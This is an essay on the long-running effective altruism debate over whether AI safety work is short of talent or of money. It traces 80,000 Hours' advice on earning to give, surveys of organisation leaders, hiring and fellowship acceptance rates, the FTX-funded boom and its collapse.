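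The best objection to Todd's view of AI safety came from someone who recruited for MIRI, in the comments on Wildeford's post. MIRI had more trouble finding excellent mathematicians than raising money, but the recruiter asked whether being unable to find a world-class researcher for $50,000 a year meant it was short of talent or of funding. With reliable funding, MIRI could run seminars at Berkeley and Stanford, employ specialist recruiters and bring in visiting professors to help it find people. Todd agreed that many organisations were short of both.

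This weakens the inference from "researchers are scarce" to "donate less", at least for organisations that knew how to use money to recruit people. A month after Todd's essay, 80,000 Hours' own *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) was more careful. It described only some of the organisations in the field as talent-constrained, particularly those with strong academic ties, and added that this was recent and that money could become the constraint again.

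### Second thoughts in 2016

After another year of this advice, MacAskill began to worry that people would overreact to it. In *Should you switch away from earning to give?* (2016), he stood by the figure of 15 per cent but wanted the right people to be the ones earning to give. In his example, Jane can either donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers, while Joe can either donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Jane would donate more, but she would give up eight papers for each $100,000 and Joe would give up only six, so if one of them is to earn to give, it should be Joe.

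MacAskill thought that people in quantitative trading, or well into another lucrative career, should wait a year or two to see how many others switched before doing so themselves. He thought someone worried about AI who could do safety work at an AI company might be an exception. He also thought software engineers should seriously consider direct work if their skills would be useful there.

MacAskill also argued that a large foundation doesn't remove the need for smaller donors. Open Philanthropy might overlook small projects, change its priorities or disagree with a donor about what matters most. If it limited its grants to a fixed share of an organisation's budget, each dollar from somebody else would let it give more. He said he wouldn't be that surprised if, within a few years, the movement was stressing its shortage of money again. He disclosed that he ran the Centre for Effective Altruism,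 which relied partly on people who earned to give.

In the comments, an Open Philanthropy employee said that money could seem more plentiful than it was because funded projects are much more visible than projects that never start. The employee suggested that 80,000 Hours list projects that had tried and failed to raise money.

MacAskill reported that only 10 per cent of attendees at a recent conference planned to earn to give long term, already below his target. He added that organisations in an informal survey called themselves only "slightly more people-constrained than funding-constrained". This was probably the survey in 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), which 16 organisations, including MIRI, AI Impacts and the Future of Humanity Institute, answered in August 2016. On a scale from 1 (mainly short of talent) to 5 (mainly short of funding),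 the average answer was 2.1. Weighted by the size of the organisation, it was 1.6, which indicates a greater shortage of talent relative to funding than "slightly" suggests.

Managers' use of time didn't quite match those answers. They spent an average of 12 per cent of their time on fundraising and 9 per cent on hiring. 80,000 Hours wondered whether the managers were neglecting recruitment or had concluded that the right candidates didn't exist.

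The charity also asked for the indifference amount for each organisation's last hire. The median of 12 answers was $307,000, but the charity didn't specify whether this meant a single donation or an annual one. Spread over four years in the job, it comes to about $77,000 a year. That was still several times what most people earning to give donated, though a successful trader could give more.

### Which forecasts came true by 2018?

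The forecast tenfold rise in donations from people earning to give did not happen in time. The forecast probably came from 80,000 Hours' *how many extra donations have we caused?*, a 2015 update based on the charity's largest known donors. It estimated that everyone earning to give had donated $1.5–3 million in total over the previous four years and would donate $30–60 million over the next three.

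Those numbers were uncertain because two donors accounted for about 80 per cent of the total that the surveyed group expected to give, and both were counting on shares in startups. The update gave the shares about a 50 per cent chance of ending up worthless. Even if the shares did well, the donors might not be able to sell them within three years.

*EA donations* (2016) quotes survey results in which 316 people who planned to earn to give reported donating $2.7 million in 2014. The *EA Survey 2017 Series* reports that 405 such people gave $4.2 million in 2015 and $5.7 million in 2016, so donations roughly doubled in two years. Different people answered each survey, and the total can change a lot if one very rich donor doesn't reply. But in the next survey, effective altruists in all careers reported donating only about $18 million in 2017. Even if all of it came from people earning to give,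 it would be less than seven times the 2014 figure.

Todd was right about Open Philanthropy, whose grants grew from around $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. Open Philanthropy then held its giving roughly steady for several years, partly to build up its staff, which fits his view that people who could spend money well were scarce.

Todd's expectation that the number of workers would lag behind funding was less accurate. The movement grew quickly between 2015 and 2017, and he later thought that the number of people might have been catching up with funding from 2017 to 2019.

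For AI safety, the shortage of people seems to have persisted. *EA doesn't have a talent gap* estimated that AI work was short of about 50 people but only a little short of money, though its author was particularly unsure about the number of people. The same article estimated that global poverty work was short of about 10 people and $86 million. These estimates support Todd on AI but contradict his claim that talent gaps in international development were as pressing as funding gaps.

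Nearly all the growth in these figures came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. A person with ordinary views about which AI projects deserved money had less reason to earn to give than in 2012, because the foundation would probably fund those projects. Someone who disagreed with its choices could still make a large difference by donating.

### New careers for people worried about AI

Todd's essay listed the skills that people working on catastrophic risks most needed. For AI, these were research, policy expertise, and the management and operations of safety institutes. He still recommended that some people earn to give, including those with an exceptional talent for trading or startups, those very unsure which cause to support, and those already doing well at earning to give.

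The December 2015 career review gave more detail about research. People could do technical research, forecast how AI would develop, or work on strategy, in companies, universities or nonprofits. Economists, philosophers and historians could contribute as well as computer scientists. For technical work, people needed to be able to do well in a top-20 master's or PhD programme in computer science or mathematics. Few people can meet that standard, which helps explain how a field with hundreds of grant applicants could be short of researchers. The review also warned that other academics didn't yet respect the subject much, but said that people who left the field could usually find good jobs in technology.

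Some readers acted on the new advice. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that by December 2016 it had identified 46 people with relevant technical training who wanted to enter AI safety research because of its work. It found them a mentor. One had taken a job at a leading AI company and another at the Cambridge centre. Michael Page, a lawyer who had been giving away most of his income, read Todd's essay and left to work at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He estimated a 75 per cent chance that he would otherwise still have been earning to give.

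Far more people intended to enter AI research than had done so. Of the 32 career changes in 2015 and 2016 that the charity rated most valuable, 16 were moves to effective altruist organisations and only two were into AI safety research. Five people had switched to earning to give and expected to donate more than $100,000 a year.

Over the next two years, 80,000 Hours gave these readers more specific instructions. Its *Topic archive* lists an AI safety syllabus from August 2016, a review of machine learning PhDs from June 2017 and a guide to machine learning engineering from November 2018. Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, wrote the engineering guide with the charity's staff.

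## If talent was scarce, why were good applicants turned away?

While 80,000 Hours was steering readers towards direct work, it asked the leaders of effective altruist organisations how much they valued their recent hires. The leaders named very large sums, yet their organisations grew slowly and rejected applicants who looked well qualified.

### What the leaders said

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports answers from 38 people, most of them senior staff at 17 organisations. Open Philanthropy, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and 80,000 Hours itself took part, as did charities working on other causes. Most of the answers came from a leaders' forum in Oakland, California, in August 2017.

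The charity repeated the exercise a year later for 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). This time 37 people responded, about two-thirds of those asked. Some skipped questions, and the question with the fewest answers got 18.

Both surveys asked about a typical recent hire. The 2018 survey asked leaders how much money would exactly make up for losing that person for three years, if the person couldn't work for any other employer during that time either. The 2017 survey asked them to imagine that nobody could have hired the person for another three years.

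| Recent hire | Median in 2017 | Median in 2018 | Range in 2018, without the top and bottom tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $380,000 to $20,000,000 |
| Junior | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3,210,000 |

Of the 27 people who gave a figure for senior staff in 2018, nine said $10 million or more. The senior hires they had in mind were mostly chief executives and directors of research or operations. The junior hires included research assistants, event organisers and web developers.

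Spread over three years, the 2018 median for a junior hire is $150,000 a year, the same amount the trader in the earlier example donates. The senior median is $1 million a year, which very few people who earn to give could match. The exact figures aren't very reliable, because the senior median had tripled since the previous year, even though 80,000 Hours called the two years' answers very similar.

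Respondents also put talent ahead of money when the questions didn't involve dollar sums, but by much less than the estimates in millions of dollars would imply. In 2018, leaders rated how much a lack of talent and a lack of funding held their organisations back, on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding. In 2017, 18 people estimated how much more good their organisation would do if it had twice the money, or twice as good a pool of applicants, for three years. The averages, weighted by the size of the organisation, were 28 per cent more with the money and 49 per cent more with the applicants.

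The 2018 survey had one question about jobs elsewhere. Respondents said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. The median for someone who could do AI strategy research was $1.43 million.

### Why didn't they hire faster?

Readers on the EA Forum were puzzled that organisations weren't hiring as fast as they could if a junior employee was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, 80,000 Hours (2018) replied that the organisations had hired perhaps 30 to 50 people over the previous year, which was more than it might seem. But it agreed that most were growing gradually and sometimes turned down people who appeared qualified. In May 2019, 80,000 Hours discussed the possible explanations at more length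 in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*.

The leaders may have been wrong. Most seem to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought, and some had probably seen the previous year's figures. It's easier to imagine losing a colleague than to imagine how the team would cope or what it could do with the money. Leaders may also have overrated their own organisations, or forgotten that when someone leaves, their manager gets time back. But they also had a reason to give lower figures, since naming a huge sum may put donors off.

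Another explanation is that the best candidate for a job can be worth far more than the next. 80,000 Hours illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose every new hire takes up management time worth $100,000 a year, and the top three applicants would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. After subtracting the management time, the first adds $50,000, the second $10,000 and the third nothing. The best applicant is only 36 per cent more productive than the second but five times as valuable. A manager in this position would try hard to keep the first person and might not hire the third, however able they looked.

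Easy fundraising could also have pushed the figures up, because an extra donation means little to an organisation that already has plenty of money.

In an appendix to the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours put the same question to staff at animal welfare and global poverty charities, and six answered. Their medians were $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, less than a tenth of the figures in the main survey. But they rated their charities' shortages of talent and money almost the same as the leaders did, after adjusting for a scale that ran from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4. Six people is a tiny sample, but the two groups described similar shortages and gave very different dollar figures, which suggests that the dollar figures are a bad measure of how hard it is to find people.

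The remaining explanations concern how hard it is to hire. The surveys asked about people whom the organisations had already found, trained and come to trust, all of which they would still have to do with a new recruit. In 2018, Open Philanthropy put applicants for research posts through a long series of tests and then a trial, but in most cases its staff couldn't tell who would fit until about two months into the trial. The person who wrote the survey question admitted in the forum comments that asking about past hires was "probably a mistake", because readers had taken the answers as the value of future hires.

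Managers were scarce too. The surveyed organisations all had fewer than 30 staff, and a manager can train only so many newcomers at once. 80,000 Hours suggested thinking of each organisation as having a limited number of hiring slots a year. Finding a better candidate for one of those slots is very valuable, but the organisation has to reject a good candidate who ranks just below those it hires. The risk of a bad hire makes managers more cautious still, because one disgruntled employee can undo the work of several good ones. 80,000 Hours had itself followed advice from the startup programme Y Combinator to "hire slowly".

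The charity didn't say which explanation mattered most, and its 2019 author was unsure. Hasty guesses and easy fundraising probably account for much of why the sums were so large, but slow vetting and a lack of managers explain the rejections far better. A leader who overestimates the value of staff ought to hire too many people. But a lack of managers can't fully explain the rejections, because in 2017 the leaders expected better applicants to help them a lot.

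#### Do hiring costs favour donating?

One commenter on the October 2018 post pointed out that these explanations strengthen the case for earning to give. If a new employee takes up scarce management time, an applicant should subtract the value of that time from the value of taking the job. A donation doesn't take up anyone's time in this way.

The survey question's author replied that donations often pay for new staff, who need just as much training, so the training burdens cancel out. The commenter answered that an organisation that has already decided how fast to grow won't spend extra money on more hires, but could raise salaries or pass the money on to other groups. The commenter was right about organisations with a fixed number of slots, though a donor then has to ask whether those other uses are any good.

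80,000 Hours had come to agree with part of this by 2019. It told people deciding whether to work at one of these organisations or donate to it that they should also consider donating to a group with less money. It also reported that employers accepted fewer than 10 per cent of applications, sometimes far fewer, and that the 20 or so organisations together had only about 20 to 40 openings a year. It advised people not to plan a career around getting one of these jobs.

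### Which skills did AI work lack?

In November 2018, between those two posts, 80,000 Hours corrected the phrase "talent gap" itself. The phrase made it sound as if any able person could help, and as if people who couldn't get a job had no talent. 80,000 Hours now said that fields lack specific skills, and listed what work on AI needed:

- machine learning researchers who understood AI safety, especially those able to do work that would define the field
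- operations staff who could run an academic institute or a nonprofit with fewer than 50 people, and who understood the issues
- strategy and policy researchers who could do "disentanglement research", which means turning a vague, confusing problem into questions that other people can study
- people with the expertise and track record to get influential government jobs, who were also knowledgeable about AI risk and dedicated to reducing it

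Few people fit any of these descriptions. The more specific the need, the harder it is to fill, so a severe shortage may mean that most people can't help. 80,000 Hours pointed out that a typical application process accepts 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as average would still accept only 3 to 30 per cent. Shortages could also end quickly. Some posts that would have been hard to fill two years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart.

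The charity's main advice was still that people who might suit one of these roles should try for it before considering earning to give. It recommended earning to give or building skills to people whose abilities didn't suit the roles. This advice was much narrower than the general message that talent was scarcer than money, which was all that many readers had heard.

A commenter on the October post had distinguished between senior and junior hires, and the distinction has held up well. Organisations concerned with the long-term future would take almost anyone who could run a research group or manage operations, because such people need little supervision and can supervise others. Junior posts had more talented applicants than places, since every junior needs someone to teach them. The commenter imagined Alice, a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that these organisations need good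 people. She gives up a promising career, spends a long time applying without success, and ends up worse off.

### The critics' case

Some critics thought that talk of a general shortage was wrong from the start. *“EA” doesn't have a talent gap* estimated that AI work was short of about 50 people, but it also described AI projects that were turning large funders away. One commenter noted that 50 would be a very large gap if the field had only about 50 people. Another pointed out an exception to the plentiful funding, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which did some work on AI and was short of money.

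Todd agreed in the comments that each cause had different needs, but still thought people who shared 80,000 Hours' priorities could generally do more good through direct work. His view is only useful to people who can get such jobs, and discussions of a talent gap left out how many people couldn't.

Around 2020, a disappointed reader of 80,000 Hours checked whether individual organisations were short of talent. Open Philanthropy wanted five generalist researchers in 2018. More than 100 people with strong CVs and similar aims applied. It interviewed 59 of them, offered 17 a three-month trial and hired five. The Effective Altruism Foundation had 66 applicants for two posts within two weeks, and a co-founder of Rethink Charity said it was turning down really strong candidates. The reader concluded that several organisations were not short of talent at all.

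The one clear exception was in AI. Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote in 2017 that AI policy badly needed disentanglement research, and that until somebody did it, even extremely talented people would struggle to contribute directly.

Open Philanthropy's hiring round shows that it had no trouble attracting good applicants, but not whether the people it rejected would have done the job as well as the five it hired. Open Philanthropy said it lacked the capacity to use all the talent available, which again suggests that hiring was limited by a shortage of managers rather than applicants.

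### The same argument in 2026

In February 2026, Nick asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why people with elite credentials still couldn't find jobs working on supposedly neglected problems. Hundreds of them seemed to apply for every post on the 80,000 Hours job board. Nick also asked why organisations didn't create more jobs if they had money and exceptional candidates, and thought the next five to ten years were vital.

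Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, gave two reasons. Applicants often have great credentials but don't quite fit the role, which may require particular skills and a lot of background knowledge about AI safety or effective altruism. A field can also need more people even when its organisations don't have the managers to absorb them. Barnes thought Nick underestimated how hard it is to coordinate a larger team.

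Nick wasn't satisfied. He said an employer with 300 good applicants would naturally pick someone who could start at once with little supervision, but that employers behave this way when applicants are plentiful. Technology companies that needed people urgently during the pandemic had hired quickly and trained those who didn't quite fit. He also asked why funders weren't spending more on middle managers and training if a lack of managers was the real problem.

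Other commenters objected to the advertising. One compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that promotes its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers, which annoys people who drove across town even though the tacos may be as good as promised. Another commenter, Alex Parry, thought organisations overvalued experience within effective altruism, so that a candidate with a couple of years in the movement could beat someone who had held far more responsibility elsewhere. If Parry is right, employers are themselves causing part of the shortage of managers.

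Barnes has defended the general claim in other forum comments (*All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*). Barnes argued that even if the effective altruism movement has enough people, the problems it works on need more, and that almost all the jobs that would help are outside its organisations. Barnes also called earning to give the best option for many people. The point about outside jobs is a fair defence of the advice to look at governments and companies, but it doesn't answer Nick's question about why nonprofits with money don't expand.

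### How many applicants get in?

Fellowships have published better figures than employers. MATS, a programme in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7 per cent), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Mentors ranked another 63 applicants highly enough for the waiting list. The programme has about 100 mentors for about 120 places, so it probably couldn't take many more fellows without finding more mentors.

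Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts around 3 per cent of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept between 1 and 5 per cent. Some are easier to enter. An applicant's account, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), gives an acceptance rate of about 18 per cent for one round of SPAR, which matches applicants with mentors' projects. The same person spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS. SPAR also rejected them at first, by mistake, and they got in only after two surprised mentors contacted them.

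These figures are for places on training programmes, and the figures for jobs are patchier and often worse. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews with experienced professionals and people involved in hiring, mentions an organisation that received 670 applications for one post. An advert for a *Hiring Associate* at GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, describes the task of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications, which would be 0.2 per cent.

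Ratios like these exaggerate the competition, because many applications are hopeless. Recruiters complained of CVs so tailored to the advert that they couldn't be authentic, and of applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. The number of suitable people per job would be more informative, but the evidence on that conflicts. One hiring manager in *New talent is coming to AI safety* routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who seemed ready to go straight to the next stage. A recruiter at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had earlier reported "way more good applicants than positions" in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*. But Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations and recruiters had published, found anecdotal reports of operations and field-building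 jobs that attracted hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom met the employer's expectations.

Seniority explains most of this conflict. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, but found that experienced researchers, research managers and heads of operations were hard to hire. Employers looking for senior operations staff mostly had to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who didn't share their aims. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they most wanted people who could lead work independently from the start.

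Job boards also show little of the senior market, as Barnes estimated that more than 80 per cent of senior hires in the movement happen without a public advert. Some employers ask headhunters instead. In *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, Lucia De Santis reports that the 80,000 Hours headhunting team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter and has helped to place more than 40 people since 2025.

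### Why supervisors are the limit

The best evidence on how the shortage of senior people leads to rejections comes from John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. His report on the EA Forum describes technical organisations that can't grow even when they have funding, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. With no time to train people, they hire only those who need little help. They also can't risk hiring mistakes, so they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, which makes it harder for outsiders to get in. A few larger organisations had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

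Teichman relied on interviewees' impressions rather than measurements, and MATS has an interest in the findings because it trains people for these jobs. But the findings fit what 80,000 Hours suspected in 2018 and make it clearer which applicants are in short supply. AI may widen the gap between experienced and junior applicants. Interviewees said experienced engineers got much more out of AI coding agents, because they could spot badly designed code that juniors accepted. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

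A shortage of supervisors doesn't justify every slow hiring process. One applicant in *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Several interviewees thought employers worried too much about hiring the wrong person and too little about leaving a post empty for months, especially if they believed time was short. Zurek also found that some fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for.

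Donors can pay for some of what is missing, as Nick suggested. In August 2026 MATS advertised for a *Recruiting Lead* (2026) who would fill more than 40 posts a year and help it double its team. Donations can fund recruiters, longer trials and management training, but they can't quickly produce people with ten years of research experience. Someone who already has that experience can fill a vacancy and also supervise juniors the organisation would otherwise have rejected.

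## What did the funding boom of 2020 to 2022 do to the advice?

By about 2019, Todd had begun to wonder whether the number of effective altruists was catching up with the money available to them. Then technology shares and cryptocurrencies rose sharply, and investors valued Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX at $18 billion. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021), Todd calculated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, up from about $10 billion in 2015. He also estimated that the movement gave away around $420 million a year and had about 7,400 active members.

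Todd estimated most of these figures "off the top of my head", and said the $46 billion could easily be wrong by $10 billion. He put the growth in committed money at 37 per cent a year by spreading it over five years, but 2015 to 2021 is six years, which gives a rate of about 29 per cent. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that the number of members hadn't grown in 2020.

About 85 per cent of the money came from two sources. Todd counted $22.5 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna and $16.5 billion from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues. Members of Giving What We Can and other medium-sized donors added only about $1 billion. The FTX founders owned most of their company, so they couldn't sell many shares without driving down the price. Todd warned that FTX's value "could easily fall 80% in a market crash", or if a competitor displaced it.

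### How large was the overhang?

Todd said the movement had a "funding overhang", meaning more money than the available people and projects could use well. He illustrated it with "semi-made-up numbers". Donors invest their money and spend 2 per cent of it a year, so that it lasts forever. They employ 30 per cent of the movement's members at $100,000 each, and whatever remains is the yearly overhang:

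Overhang = (committed money × 2%) − (members × 30% × $100,000)

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them | $75 million | $225 million |
| Yearly overhang | $125 million | $775 million |

The number of members tripled, but the money grew fivefold and the overhang about sixfold. The result depends most on the 2 per cent, as changing one assumption at a time shows:

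| Change to the 2021 figures | Yearly overhang |
|---|---|
| Donors can spend 4% a year | $1,775 million |
| They employ 60% of members | $550 million |
| Each employee costs $200,000 | $550 million |
| FTX loses 80% of its value | $511 million |

Todd chose 2 per cent because studies of past markets suggested that an investor could spend 2 to 3 per cent of a portfolio of mainly shares each year without shrinking it. In a footnote, he said donors willing to use up the money over 30 years could spend 3 to 4 per cent. MacAskill (2022), in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, assumed a return of 5 per cent after inflation, which would raise the overhang to almost $2.3 billion. Even an 80 per cent fall in FTX's value would have left the overhang four times as large as in 2015, so Todd could give his warning and still expect it to last.

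The other two assumptions have to change a lot to remove the surplus. Even if donors employed all 7,500 members, they would have $250 million a year left. But the formula leaves out everything donors buy besides members' labour, such as malaria nets, computing time and research by academics outside the movement. Todd's estimates of actual giving, $160 million in 2015 and $420 million in early 2020, provide a better check. Subtracting them from the yearly incomes in the table leaves $40 million in 2015 and $580 million in 2021. So the surplus was probably small when Todd first wrote about it and large by the time of the boom.

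None of these sums is specific to AI safety. Todd thought the overhang was largest in movement building and in "longtermist" causes, which aim to protect the long-term future and include AI risk. He explained that donors who cared about pandemics could pay existing biosecurity experts, but AI safety had no such profession, so spending money on it took longer.

### The jobs Todd valued most

Todd concluded that the movement most needed researchers who could think of new ways to spend large sums well, founders and managers who could run big projects, and grantmakers who could judge them. He would typically choose one additional person suited to such a role over a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often over one giving $10 million. For supporting roles, such as research assistants, operations specialists and machine learning engineers, he put the equivalent donation at $400,000 to $4 million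 a year.

These figures were his personal judgments, and they were much higher than the roughly $1 million a year that leaders' answers had implied for a senior hire in 2018. In an October 2021 talk, *What does the growth of EA mean for our priorities and level of ambition?*, Todd explained the comparison by imagining that he could "magically create" either a donor or a person who fitted the role. A real applicant would still have to account for the next-best candidate, who would otherwise have been hired.

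Todd thought a small chance of getting a leading role could still be worth a lot. If the role is worth $3 million a year in donations, a 10 per cent chance of getting it is worth $300,000 a year. The trader who gives $150,000 a year would need only a 5 per cent chance to justify trying. But Todd warned that leading roles required unusual independence, deep knowledge of effective altruism and a lot of trust, and that everyone needed a backup plan. He estimated that there were about 240 supporting jobs a year for about 1,000 people early in their careers.

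He advised people early in their careers to consider other options very seriously before earning to give. He also encouraged those already doing it to think about switching, especially if they had no chance of an enormous payoff, such as from selling a startup. In the October talk, he suggested they do a serious round of job applications.

Todd made exceptions for people with unusually high earnings, personal constraints or no other job that suited them. Like MacAskill in 2016, he thought smaller donors could still fund projects that Open Philanthropy missed, and added that they could save their money until funding was scarcer. In the talk, he also admitted that the term "funding overhang" had wrongly made it sound easy to get money, much as "talent constrained" had made it sound easy to get a job.

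### How one fortune changed everyone else's choice

Bankman-Fried was the movement's most successful example of earning to give. He heard the argument for it in 2012 from MacAskill, whom he met when MacAskill was giving a talk at MIT. He later founded FTX and the trading firm Alameda. By May 2022, MacAskill was citing an estimated fortune of $24 billion, almost all of which Bankman-Fried intended to give away. 80,000 Hours featured him on its website as a model of an ambitious, high-impact career.

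Todd wrote in 2021 that FTX was "arguably a huge vindication of the idea of earning to give", but that the growth in funding made the option less valuable for the next person. Both claims can be true, because one person had shown that earning to give could produce billions, and that money made an ordinary donor's $50,000 less important.

Under the production function from earlier, a researcher's dollar value rises in proportion to the money available. Including the FTX fortune raises Todd's total by 56 per cent, from $29.6 billion. If donors' spending on AI safety rises by the same proportion and the number of researchers stays the same, the indifference amount in the starting case of the trader example rises from $100,000 to $156,000. That is more than the trader's $150,000 donation, so the trader should now take the job, even though the trader, the runner-up and the work are the same as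 before.

Bankman-Fried's success also encouraged people to aim for extreme wealth. Todd pointed out that only about 1,000 people were seriously planning their careers around effective altruism in 2015, and one of them had since become the world's richest person under 30. He called these "pretty good odds". But the odds are hard to estimate from a single case. With one success among 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180.

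MacAskill similarly argued that spending $200 to send someone on an introductory retreat would pay for itself if it had more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of producing a donor who gave $100 million. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every future dollar at full value. In the same essay, MacAskill said that spending the money already available on AI risk and similar causes would be "a truly enormous challenge". If he was right, another $100 million would do less good than the calculation implies.

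### What did the FTX Future Fund pay for?

FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry lists MacAskill among the people who ran it, so he helped distribute some of the money he wrote about. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in the fund's first four months.

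AI received 76 of them, more than any other area, but only about $20 million of the money. That was still more than ten times what the field's two main organisations had spent in the whole of 2014. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates about $32 million on a longer count that leaves out grants made after 1 August. The grants ranged from stipends for students to support for whole research groups:

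- $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model
- $1.5 million for a Cornell mathematics professor, with students and collaborators, to work on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend
- up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students
- more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research and study, mostly in AI safety

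FTX and its founders put far more into a single AI company, Anthropic. It received $500 million, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, which cites The New York Times. The money bought shares in a company that builds advanced AI.

The Future Fund tried to get around the shortage of grantmakers by recruiting more than 100 "regrantors", people outside its staff who each had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away. Its staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants. The fund liked the results and said it would have missed most of these opportunities otherwise. But more than half of the regrantors hadn't made a grant by June, and they had used only about $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them.

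The fund also invited applications from anyone, received more than 1,700 and accepted 4 per cent. Beckstead and colleagues had hoped to attract technology founders who were sympathetic to the cause but not yet working on it. Few applied, and most of the promising applications came from people already in the field or in effective altruism. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while the fund wanted projects that would start small and grow once they had shown results.

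This is good evidence for Todd's view that founders were scarcer than money, since the fund was trying hard to find them. It's weaker evidence about how many founders a longer search could find. One commenter pointed out that the application window was only three weeks, which is very short for someone with a full-time job and no plan.

### Who left their jobs?

The boom clearly affected Jeff Kaufman's decision to stop earning to give. He had gone back to Google in 2017 because he couldn't find direct work that suited him. In *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory*, Kaufman (2022) put the growth in funding first among his reasons for leaving. According to a timeline on his site, a friend at 80,000 Hours got him thinking about biosecurity in March 2022. Three days later he wrote that he was reconsidering because there was "so much more money available in the EA movement". He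 gave notice in May and started his new job in June.

Kaufman could choose among three organisations he was strongly considering. For people without an offer, the Future Fund had made more than 30 grants to develop skills or change careers, worth between $1,450 and $175,000 each. One gave an individual $37,500 to do research on AI safety. In another case, a regrantor offered a law student funding to work on biosecurity policy, and the fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm. These quick grants let people try direct work without waiting for a vacancy, but gave much less security than a permanent job.

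The boom had paid for more jobs, but ordinary vacancies were still hard to get. Rethink Priorities (2022), a research organisation that was expanding quickly, had 1,636 applicants for 17 roles in its latest hiring round. It estimated that about a third of them were committed effective altruists, which comes to about 32 for each role.

### Worries about easy money

In spring 2022, effective altruists began to argue about how so much money was affecting them. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a later essay, lists several popular posts from those months, including "The Vultures Are Circling", which claimed that people were telling each other online how to get grants: "all I had to do was pretend to care about x". The post gave the example of the Atlas Fellowship, which offered $50,000 scholarships with no conditions and had received $5 million from the Future Fund to support talented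 high school students. The programmer Ben Kuhn argued that grift was a bigger risk than bad publicity.

MacAskill shared some of these worries. He remembered an office in an estate agent's basement where salaries started at £15,000, and he thought visible luxury would put off the people the movement most wanted. He also worried that easy funding could keep mediocre projects alive when their staff would do more good elsewhere, and tempt people to adopt funders' beliefs. Still, he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little with the money. He suggested making many small grants to see what worked, even if most achieved nothing.

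MacAskill mentioned in the essay that FTX might crash, but he didn't consider whether Bankman-Fried had made the money honestly. A commenter on the later essay said this question was missing.

The boom was fading by July 2022. Markets had fallen, and GiveWell, which only months earlier had more money than it could use, announced that it no longer expected to have enough for all the good opportunities it found. That month, in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, Todd suggested talking instead about the funding bar, meaning how cost-effective a project must be to deserve money. He guessed that the bar for longtermist causes had fallen from 10 units in 2015 to 2, and had since risen to 3.

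A reader complained that 80,000 Hours kept popularising simple ideas and then correcting them. Todd partly agreed, and called earning to give the earliest and most damaging example, but he didn't think "funding overhang" had led anyone into the wrong career. He thought a twofold change in the bar shouldn't affect many decisions, though a fivefold or tenfold change might. By that standard, the fall from 10 to 2 was large enough to justify leaving a job taken for its pay, but the later rise to 3 was too small a reason to go back.

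## What did the collapse of FTX change for donors and job seekers?

In early November 2022, the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported a potential conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX had spent, invested or given away much of it. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

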